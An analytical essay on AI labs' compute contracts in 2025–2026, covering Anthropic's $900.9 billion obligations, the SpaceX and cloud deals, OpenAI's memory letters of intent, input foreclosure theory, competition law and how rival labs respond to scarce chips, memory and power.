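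Nobody can sue a company for missing a target it set itself. OpenAI changed its own target by hundreds of billions of dollars twice in eight months. A rival that scaled back its plans because of the $1.4 trillion target would have been reacting to a figure that lasted about three months. Suppliers and investors can still learn from the targets what OpenAI hopes to do, but not how much of the spending OpenAI itself would cover. Its forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, and Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction.

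Some of the planned spending is under contract, but OpenAI has disclosed little about what it would owe if it cancelled. The company isn't publicly listed, and *Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), says its listing is now expected in 2027. OpenAI's suppliers report their backlog, but those figures don't show when the customer may cancel. A rival therefore can't tell whether OpenAI is bound to spend most of the $856 billion or only a small part of it.

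### The Nvidia letter of intent

Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent in September 2025. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into service. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, and usually neither owes the other anything if the talks fail. In November 2025, Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never sign a final agreement.

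Nvidia originally planned to invest in OpenAI in stages, as data centres opened, which would have given rivals some reason to expect that capacity to be built. In February 2026 it instead agreed to buy a $30 billion equity stake in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round. OpenAI can spend that cash on compute or on anything else.

The letter may still have had some influence while it lasted. Other chip makers could infer from it that OpenAI was likely to remain a large Nvidia customer, and other labs could infer that OpenAI might soon have much more money. But a competitor who read it carefully would have discounted the $100 billion heavily. Lenders also seem cautious about such letters. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reviews recent financing for AI hardware and lists Project Matador, a development by the energy company Fermi that rests on a non-binding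 letter of intent, among the deals still waiting.

### A high cap and a short exit

SpaceX first described its agreements with Anthropic in a May 2026 filing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Payments over the full term would total nearly $45 billion, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice in the first three months, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic had therefore committed to only about six months of payments, which would total at most $7.5 billion, or a sixth of the headline figure.

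The two companies then enlarged the deal, and by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, ending both agreements would cost Anthropic three months of payments, about $9.3 billion, or 8% of the $120.5 billion maximum.

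SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. This weakens the agreements as a strategic commitment by Anthropic, because even if Anthropic intends to use the chips in 2028, rivals can't be confident that it will still have them.

Flexible capacity also costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic named this as a main reason for its operating loss that quarter. Anthropic probably paid the extra partly to get chips quickly during a shortage and partly for the right to give them back.

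### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic published its contract terms because it was preparing to go public. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times before the shares were priced on 18 November. In its 10 November amendment, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

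Anthropic's payments rise steeply after the first year. It has committed to pay about $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. That is roughly three times its current spending on compute and infrastructure, which was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year.

News reports in October gave lower totals because Anthropic had left the overall figure blank in its first filing. Journalists added up the parts themselves, and they chose different parts:

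- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, combined $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027 with $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.
- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips.
- Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also arrived at $750 billion, from a draft of the prospectus, but included up to $150 billion that was still under negotiation.
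- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

On 2 November Anthropic gave the missing figure as $895.4 billion, which includes contracts signed after 30 September. It also raised its minimum payment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, as Rijo notes. Eight days later, the $895.4 billion figure rose to $900.9 billion.

Some of the October figures also mixed minimums with maximums. Kahn says Anthropic pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That equals the three cloud companies' minimums as of October plus SpaceX's $120.5 billion, which is a maximum that Anthropic may never reach.

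### The three cloud contracts

Anthropic's firmest large obligations are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026) lists their terms and calculates the yearly averages in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
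| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or, tranche by tranche, for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

All three contracts are take-or-pay, so if Anthropic spent only $80 billion of its $110 billion Amazon commitment by April 2036, it would still owe the remaining $30 billion. Microsoft's contract is divided into tranches, so if a building is late, Anthropic could be released from part of that commitment. Anthropic also expects to buy $125–150 billion more capacity on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, between 2028 and 2031. Sean notes that Anthropic leaves this purchase out of its table of obligations.

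A minimum affects a company's behaviour only if the company would otherwise have spent less. Together the three minimums average about $34 billion a year, slightly below Anthropic's current compute bill from all suppliers. If its needs stayed level, Anthropic could meet the minimums by moving its short-term rentals to these three companies. If its needs fell well below today's, the minimums would start to affect its behaviour, because additional computing would cost it nothing until it reached them. It would then have a reason to keep the chips busy by cutting prices or training more models. The same effect made capacity a credible threat in Dixit's model.

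### Obligations with conditions

According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in compute commitments is in arrangements that someone can still terminate or that depend on a condition, such as the supplier obtaining financing, a building or a permit. The cloud company Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money for its part. If Lambda, another cloud company, fails to secure the lease on its facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. The commitment with the chip designer AMD still depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms, which makes it closer to a framework than a finished contract.

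Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments before October 2027, so most of the uncertainty is about later years. That is less than two months of payments to SpaceX at the full rate, so the SpaceX agreements seem not to be among the conditional commitments. If the remaining $681.6 billion includes payments for months in which Anthropic could cancel those agreements, then less than $681.6 billion is firm.

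These conditions mostly protect Anthropic from paying for a data centre that never opens. For example, Anthropic is free of its obligation to Lambda if Lambda can't get its building. The conditions don't protect Anthropic from a fall in its own sales, although many of its customers can cancel at short notice. If Lambda opens on time, Anthropic is still bound by the contract even if it no longer needs the chips.

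### Leases, power and finished buildings

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Under the Anthropic Direct programme, partners provide the sites and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

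Some of Anthropic's data-centre power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. After returning the chips, it could still owe for electricity for another 15 years, which would give it a reason to install new chips even if it would rather shrink. It keeps some freedom at the start by reserving data-centre space early and waiting to order chips until it knows more about what it needs.

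A company that has already built a data centre has no contract to cancel, but it can often find a tenant. SpaceX, which rents part of Colossus to Anthropic, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026 that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. If so, little of SpaceX's investment was sunk at that point, well below the 60% needed to keep a rival out in the earlier resale example. A take-or-pay customer whose contract forbids subletting would lose the full minimum payment even during such a shortage.

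### How much of this rivals can see

Before the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's competitors knew about its largest deals mainly from announcements. Anthropic had signed with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April, so its rivals planned for at least six months without its full account of the terms. OpenAI's rivals still don't have a full account from OpenAI of the terms of its largest deals.

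*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus but blacked out the prices of chip pods and the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. A rival can learn that Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion but can't work out how much computing that will buy, the quantity that matters in Dixit's model.

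Reading suppliers' filings helps only a little. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which were named in both sides' filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. To find the commitment, a reader would have to know to check Akamai's filings.

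A contract that is easy to leave may also be easier to keep private. When the SEC asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed its agreements with Anthropic, SpaceX replied that US rules require a company to file an ordinary business contract if the company substantially depends on it, and that a contract either side could end on 90 days' notice didn't fit that description. Rivals can therefore infer that a large contract a company does file is more likely to be hard to leave. In this case, they could also learn about the exit terms from Anthropic, the buyer, which described its October terms with SpaceX in its prospectus.

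### Renegotiation and default

Even a contract with no exits binds the buyer only as far as the supplier can and will enforce it. Some suppliers seem too dependent on one lab to enforce theirs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the labs' largest commitments with their suppliers' yearly revenue. The commitment is 9.9 times revenue at Oracle, 2,057 times at the power and data-centre developer SB Energy and 3,133 times at Nscale. If the lab asked for a lower price, such a supplier might have nobody else to sell to. On this view, it would always give in, rivals would know that, and the contract would not bind the lab.

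A small example shows where this argument holds. Suppose a lab owes $100 for capacity that is now worth only $70 to it. If the lab leaves, the supplier can rent the capacity to someone else for $60, or for $20 if the market is very weak, and claim the shortfall from the lab. The table shows the least the supplier should accept from the lab in a new deal.

| | Another tenant would pay $60 | Another tenant would pay $20 |
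|---|---|---|
| Supplier can recover the whole shortfall | $100 | $100 |
| Supplier can recover a fifth of it | $68 | $36 |

If the supplier can recover the whole shortfall, it has no reason to offer a discount, however dependent it is on the lab. Its dependence matters only when the lab can't pay or when collecting would be slow or expensive. For example, a young supplier with loan payments due next month may accept a poor deal because it can't wait two years for a court case to finish. Its lenders may resist because the lab's contract is often security for their loans, and they can have a say in any change to it.

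Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a much stronger position. Anthropic's $110.0 billion commitment is about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business, by Sean's calculation, so Amazon could survive a dispute. But Amazon has another reason to be lenient, because its notes were convertible into shares worth about $152.8 billion at the price of Anthropic's share offering, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Forcing Anthropic into bankruptcy over the cloud contract could cost Amazon more than the contract is worth. Seven other suppliers or would-be suppliers each have less at stake, but together they agreed to buy $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares.

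Bankruptcy limits how binding a compute contract can be. US law lets a bankrupt company reject contracts it hasn't finished performing, and the suppliers then claim damages alongside its other creditors. Anthropic isn't close to bankruptcy. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it must pay over the following year. It can also defer some payments, because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent on leased chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56. Anthropic's payments will be harder to meet after 2027, when they rise to an average of $117 billion a year, compared with revenue that was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

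A discount may change less for rivals than it seems to. In all four cases in the example, the lab values the capacity at $70, more than any other tenant would pay, so a sensible new deal lowers the rent and leaves the chips with the lab. Rivals then face a competitor that has the same amount of compute and pays less for it.

Commitments to capacity that nobody has built yet are less binding, because the lab and its supplier can agree not to build it. Dropping the last two buildings of a planned campus saves construction costs, and the two companies can share the savings, but rivals then have less compute to compete against. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments falls due after 2030, and some of that will pay for buildings and chips that don't exist yet. A rival has more reason to plan around a site where servers are already arriving than around a contract of the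 same value for 2032.

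## Securing scarce chips, memory and power before rivals

A compute contract can also hurt rivals by leaving them less to buy. In Dixit's model, capacity deters a rival because it changes how its owner will behave later. But a lab that reserves most of next year's memory chips hurts a rival even if the lab's own plans never change, because the rival must pay more for the remaining chips or do without. Economists call this input foreclosure.

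### How a firm gains from a rival's higher costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Much of the earlier debate was about predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up, then tries to recover its losses. Raising a rival's costs can pay off sooner because the rival doesn't have to leave the market. When its costs rise, it sells less, and the other firm can immediately sell more at a higher price.

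The earlier two-firm example shows how this works if neither firm has built capacity in advance and each unit costs 60. Suppose the first firm ties up enough of some input to raise its rival's unit cost by 12.

| | First firm's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Price | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreclosure | 60 | 60 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| Only the rival pays more | 60 | 72 | 84 | 576 | 144 |
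| Both pay more | 72 | 72 | 88 | 256 | 256 |

The first firm would pay up to 176 for contracts that hurt only its rival. But heavy buying usually raises the price for the buyer too, and in this example the first firm gains only if its own unit cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. Customers lose whether or not the first firm gains. In the earlier example, customers gained when the first firm built 30 units of capacity and the rival entered anyway, because the price fell to 75.

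Thomas Krattenmaker and Salop turned the theory into a legal test in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986). A firm's conduct must significantly raise its rivals' costs, and this must let the firm raise its own prices. If one lab's memory costs doubled while several others were well supplied, the others would probably keep prices down, and the second condition would not be met.

A compute contract can foreclose rivals only if supply is nearly fixed for some years, since high prices would otherwise soon bring in more. The buyer must also take a large share of that supply, and rivals must lack good substitutes and existing contracts of their own.

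### OpenAI's letters of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK hynix, two of the three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips. Manufacturers make DRAM chips on silicon wafers, so they measure capacity in wafers per month.

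The three companies described the deal differently, but none described an order. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". SK Group (2025) presented up to 900,000 wafers as OpenAI's demand for HBM alone, more than double the whole industry's HBM capacity at the time, and left the actual volumes to later talks. Samsung treated the number as a projection of OpenAI's memory demand, which it would help meet.

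Even so, the number alarmed other buyers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* compared it with 2025 global DRAM capacity of about 2.07 million wafers a month. But press reports gave 2029 as the date for reaching 900,000. If total capacity grew by 10% a year until then, OpenAI's share would be about 30%. SK Group's comparison implies that most of the HBM would have to come from production lines not yet built, so the letters were at least partly a request for new supply.

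Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* describes the deals as purchases of uncut wafers, which would let OpenAI decide later what kind of memory to make from them. Stockpiling these wafers would look more like hoarding, since OpenAI couldn't use them until another company had turned them into memory. But SK Group's statement describes SK hynix as a supplier of HBM products.

The plans behind the letters have since changed. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion of their data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. In September OpenAI's head in Korea said the data centres planned there with Samsung and SK were taking longer than expected, and explained that OpenAI now needs a somewhat different kind of data centre from the one it had in mind a year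 earlier, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*. Some memory seems to be on its way, because Samsung is reportedly supplying HBM for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, according to TrendForce.

At the end of October 2026 Sam Altman returned to Korea, where he met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman. In *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, Jie (2026) names securing enough memory as one of the two problems Altman faced, and notes that the 900,000 wafers had been a target, not a binding order. Neither supplier announced a new memory deal after the visit, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. OpenAI probably would not have needed to seek more memory if it had already secured 40% of the world's supply.

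The letters could still have raised rivals' costs by frightening other buyers into ordering early. The Deep Dive reports that DRAM contract prices surged afterwards, and that in December 2025 Micron, the third large maker, closed its consumer brand Crucial to serve data centres instead. The timing is consistent with this, but IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) attributed the shortage more simply to demand from AI data centres in general. The letters may have started the rush sooner, but they can't explain why prices kept rising after OpenAI's plans began to slip. By August 2026 phone makers' memory costs were more than 300% higher than a year earlier, according to IDC (2026).

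### Who has reserved the memory

The binding contracts came later, mostly from other buyers. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements typically run for five years. Customers pay deposits, and prices follow the market within an agreed range, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Counting volumes still under negotiation, SK hynix considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029.

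Samsung had signed long-term memory contracts with 10 large customers by late October 2026 and was negotiating with 10 more. It aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under such contracts, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI and cloud companies across the industry are signing three- to five-year contracts. The market researcher IDC estimates that multi-year agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of all available memory capacity, counting both DRAM and the flash memory used for storage, according to Faisal (2026), in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*.

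Memory makers take years to expand supply. SK hynix began building its M15X plant in the spring of 2024 and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. On the same schedule, a plant begun now would reach full capacity in the second half of 2029. New plants also add less memory than they used to, because HBM takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory. Samsung expects the next two generations of HBM to need larger chips and more layers of wiring. SK hynix is also pacing its equipment purchases to demand. It expects the shortage to last through 2030, while Samsung expects tight supply at least through 2028.

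*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027 and the big cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by more than 60%. If AI buyers started with half the memory and increased their use by 60% while supply grew by 25%, everyone else would have 10% less. The actual reduction may be smaller, since part of the extra spending will go on higher prices and on things other than memory.

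The other conditions for foreclosure hold only in part. Together, AI companies take half the memory, but they compete with one another for it. SK hynix's 14 customers each hold a little under 4% of its capacity on average, though the largest probably hold much more. Latecomers have little chance of getting memory for 2027, because manufacturers had settled much of that year's allocation by August, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). For later years, Samsung is still signing customers, including makers of phones, cars and network equipment.

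Early signers may also pay less than latecomers. If the top of a contract's price range is below what a new buyer would have to pay, the shortage raises the latecomer's costs more than the early signer's, which is a condition for input foreclosure. The memory makers haven't published these ranges, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is.

Phone and PC makers are the most visible losers so far. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, while the average price rises to $682. Sales of phones under $100 had already fallen by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. But most AI companies don't compete with phone makers and gain nothing from weakening them, so by Krattenmaker and Salop's test, the phone makers were mostly outbid.

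Foreclosure is more plausible among chip designers than among labs, because labs usually get their memory inside chips from companies such as Nvidia or Broadcom. In July 2026 Samsung and Broadcom signed a $200 billion memorandum covering memory and chip manufacturing until 2030, and SK signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for more than $500 billion of AI infrastructure, including memory (Nam 2026, *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*). Neither is a final contract, but if they became binding, they would help every lab that uses Nvidia's or Broadcom's chips and could hurt competing chip designers and the labs that depend on them.

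The same thing happens further down the supply chain, where labs rent finished computing capacity. Amazon's cloud business is reportedly sold out into 2028. A new lab may therefore be unable to rent a large block of capacity there at any ordinary price, even though Amazon doesn't particularly want to keep it out.

### Packaging, turbines and grid connections

Packaging and power are bottlenecks as well as memory. A processor and its HBM have to be joined on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. A data centre needs power from the grid or its own gas turbines, and three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the large turbines.

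| Input | How suppliers allocate it | What buyers have reserved | How fast supply can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Multi-year contracts with deposits | About half of capacity | Nearly three years for a new plant |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC divides capacity among its customers | About 60% of 2026 demand from Nvidia, by a 2025 estimate | TSMC set out to double capacity in 2025 |
| Gas turbines | Buyers pay to reserve a production slot | About four years of GE Vernova's planned output | GE Vernova plans about a fifth more output by 2028 |
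| Grid connections | Queues run by utilities under public rules | Varies by region, with many duplicate requests | Up to seven years for large sites in northern Virginia |

Packaging comes closest to having a single dominant buyer. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would account for about 60% of 2026 demand for TSMC's main packaging process, compared with 15% for Broadcom and 11% for AMD. But packaging supply has grown much faster than memory supply. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to do so again in 2025, so reserving one year's output gives Nvidia only a short lead. Intel and specialist packaging firms offer alternatives, although moving a finished chip design to another process takes months of engineering.

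GE Vernova had about 80 gigawatts of turbine orders and paid reservations at the end of 2025, and it plans to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. A company that places its first order now may have to wait until around 2030. However, many of the buyers in the queue are ordinary electric utilities, and no AI company is known to hold a large share of the orders. Alphabet guarantees its energy partners' equipment purchases, which helps those partners order early.

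A utility generally can't sell all of a region's connections to the highest bidder, but its queue can fill up with requests for power that nobody intends to use. Developers often apply in several places for one project because applying is cheap. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule for AEP Ohio, a large utility, under which new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The dropped requests had made the queue look more than twice as long as it was, though developers probably didn't file them to block competitors.

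### Insurance or exclusion

Most buyers would say they sign these contracts to avoid running short, which is a good reason to order early even for a lab that doesn't care what happens to its rivals. If suppliers could guarantee every lab enough memory, buyers worried only about shortages would order less, while buyers trying to exclude rivals would look for another input to tie up.

Evidence on whether companies buy supply to keep it from rivals has to come from what they do with it. A large unused stock would be suspicious, especially if its owner refused to sell it for more than the chips were worth to its own business. But idle chips alone aren't enough evidence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked data centres with power. Some memory buyers seem to be stretching their supply. SK hynix has described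 customers switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones so that they can build more AI systems from a limited supply. A company buying memory just to keep it from others wouldn't need to economise like this.

An exclusivity clause would be stronger evidence, because a buyer that wants only insurance needs its own order delivered and has no reason to stop the supplier from selling the rest to others. The published accounts of the SK hynix agreements mention deposits and price ranges but no exclusivity, and Samsung's continued search for customers suggests that its existing contracts allow it to take on more. Resale bans are harder to interpret. A buyer that wanted only insurance wouldn't ask for one, because it would want to be able to resell its surplus, but a supplier might insist on one to stop its customers from undercutting it.

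Several large companies sell scarce compute to their competitors. Google and SpaceX, for example, both have their own AI labs but supply Anthropic. If either had mainly wanted to deprive other labs of compute, it could have kept the chips. Each may still value the option to stop selling later, and SpaceX preserved that option by agreeing to a short notice period.

On this evidence, insurance is the better explanation for most of the contracts. But buying as insurance can make a shortage worse. SK hynix's customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply, and a buyer that expects to receive half of its order has reason to double it. Deposits discourage over-ordering, as AEP Ohio's payment rule did, but they also favour companies with plenty of cash. If the 2027 supply is already sold, a small lab faces the same problem whether earlier buyers meant to protect themselves or to block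 rivals.

### The competition-law tests

American courts have treated a buyer's motive as important since at least the Alcoa ruling of 1945. The government accused Alcoa of buying up bauxite, the ore of aluminium, to keep it from competitors. Buying ore for future needs was lawful, so the appeals court treated the accusation as a question of intent. It let stand the trial judge's finding in Alcoa's favour, but still ruled against the company as a monopolist, partly because of how it had expanded capacity. Alcoa had earlier obtained promises from several power companies not to supply electricity to any other aluminium producer. A 1912 court decree cancelled those promises, and Krattenmaker and Salop later used them as an example of paying a supplier to exclude others.

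In cases about exclusive contracts, later courts have looked at how much of the market the contract closes to others. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a 20-year contract for all the coal a power plant needed, because it covered less than 1% of the relevant market. In the 2001 Microsoft case, an appeals court remarked that plaintiffs usually need to show that roughly 40% or 50% of the market is closed. Those cases concerned sellers shut out from customers, but a court could ask the same question about buyers shut out from supply.

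OpenAI's supposed 40% of DRAM would come close to that threshold, but the letters didn't oblige OpenAI to buy anything or, as far as is known, stop the makers from selling to others. The AI industry's combined share, at half, is above 40%, but it is split among many competing buyers. A court would normally look at one company's contracts, though it might consider the combined effect of many similar contracts.

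A buyer that simply overpays is even harder to challenge. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the bidding had pushed the larger company's costs above the prices it charged for its own products, and that the company was likely to recover the losses later. A profitable cloud company that outbids a small lab for memory would probably avoid liability easily under this test. Under Salop and Scheffman's theory, raising a rival's costs can be profitable from the start, so the test may miss some harmful cases.

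Regulators have looked more closely at partnerships in which a cloud company both funds a lab and supplies its compute. In January 2025 the FTC's staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing resources and engineers, make it costly for a lab to change its cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two months later Britain's competition authority decided it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of the lab.

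The main cases from the memory shortage are against sellers. A California class action accuses Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of fixing prices and using the move to HBM to disguise cuts in the supply of older memory (James, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*). In July 2026 Korean prosecutors raided three suppliers of the small chips that connect AI processors to memory, also over alleged price-fixing (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*).

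If the sellers did hold back supply, they caused some of the shortage blamed on AI buyers. In November, the court refused the three memory makers' request to dismiss the class action. CNews' *К подорожанию памяти на 500% привел ценовой сговор Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) notes that the case could now make internal company documents public. Those documents might also show whether any AI company asked for exclusivity.

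## What rivals do in response

A lab whose competitors have already reserved the chips, memory or data centres it wants can sign contracts of its own, find another way to get compute, or reduce how much it needs. Most companies combine several of the responses below.

| Response | What it requires | What it costs | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the commitment | Cash or credit, and confidence in future sales | Payments that fall due even if sales drop | Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
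| Rent from a competitor | A competitor with capacity to spare | High rent and dependence on a rival | Anthropic and Google at SpaceX |
| Trade equity for capacity | Shares that a supplier wants to own | Part of the company's future value | Amazon's April 2026 investment in Anthropic |
| Design its own chips | Years of engineering and very large orders | Development, plus a place in the same factory queues | Amazon's Trainium, OpenAI's Jalapeño |
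| Use less compute per result | Skilled researchers | Little, but rivals can copy the methods | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Specialise | A market that doesn't need the best general model | Sales in every other market | Cursor |
| Leave the frontier | Another business to move into | The chance of having the best model | 01.AI |

### What each response takes

To match a rival's commitment, a lab needs customers who will stay, or investors who will cover the cost if they don't. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations. As of June 2026, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and much of that revenue can end at short notice. Anthropic now offers lower prices to customers who sign non-cancelable multi-year contracts, giving up some revenue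 to pass part of the risk to them.

Renting from a competitor is usually faster. Even Google, which designs its own chips, pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). The contract could bring SpaceX about $30 billion, but Google can give notice after the end of 2026 and is bound to pay only about $5.5 billion, Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The drawback is that the supplier is also a rival. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could learn about Anthropic's business from its orders.

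A young lab can also offer shares. In April 2026, Amazon signed a ten-year cloud contract with Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in it, with $5 billion paid at once and the rest depending on milestones. According to the investment firm InterCapital, the $5 billion was invested at a valuation of $380 billion, the same as in Anthropic's February funding round. At the end of May, other investors paid 2.27 times the February share price, which would make Amazon's $5 billion stake worth about $11.4 billion. Anthropic might therefore have raised the same money for less than half as many shares if it had been able to wait.

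Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that taking investment from a compute supplier also makes labs less careful with compute. An ordinary investor wants a company to keep its compute bill down, but an investor that sells the compute earns more when the bill goes up.

Designing a chip frees a company from Nvidia's prices but not from the shortages of memory and packaging, which the new chip also needs. Project Rainier, an Amazon supercomputer in Indiana, had nearly 500,000 of the company's own Trainium chips when it came online in October 2025, all dedicated to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle*. OpenAI started later with its own chip, Jalapeño. Anthropic has mostly learned to use other companies' chips instead. Its software can divide work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but Forlini reports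 that this took "years of significant investment to build".

The best-known example of a rival using less compute is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Grogan writes that its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure covers a final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The underlying model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, and it does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory. DeepSeek published its methods, so a lab with 20 times the compute can also use them to train a larger model. Efficiency therefore probably helps a follower match what the leaders last achieved more than it helps the follower overtake them.

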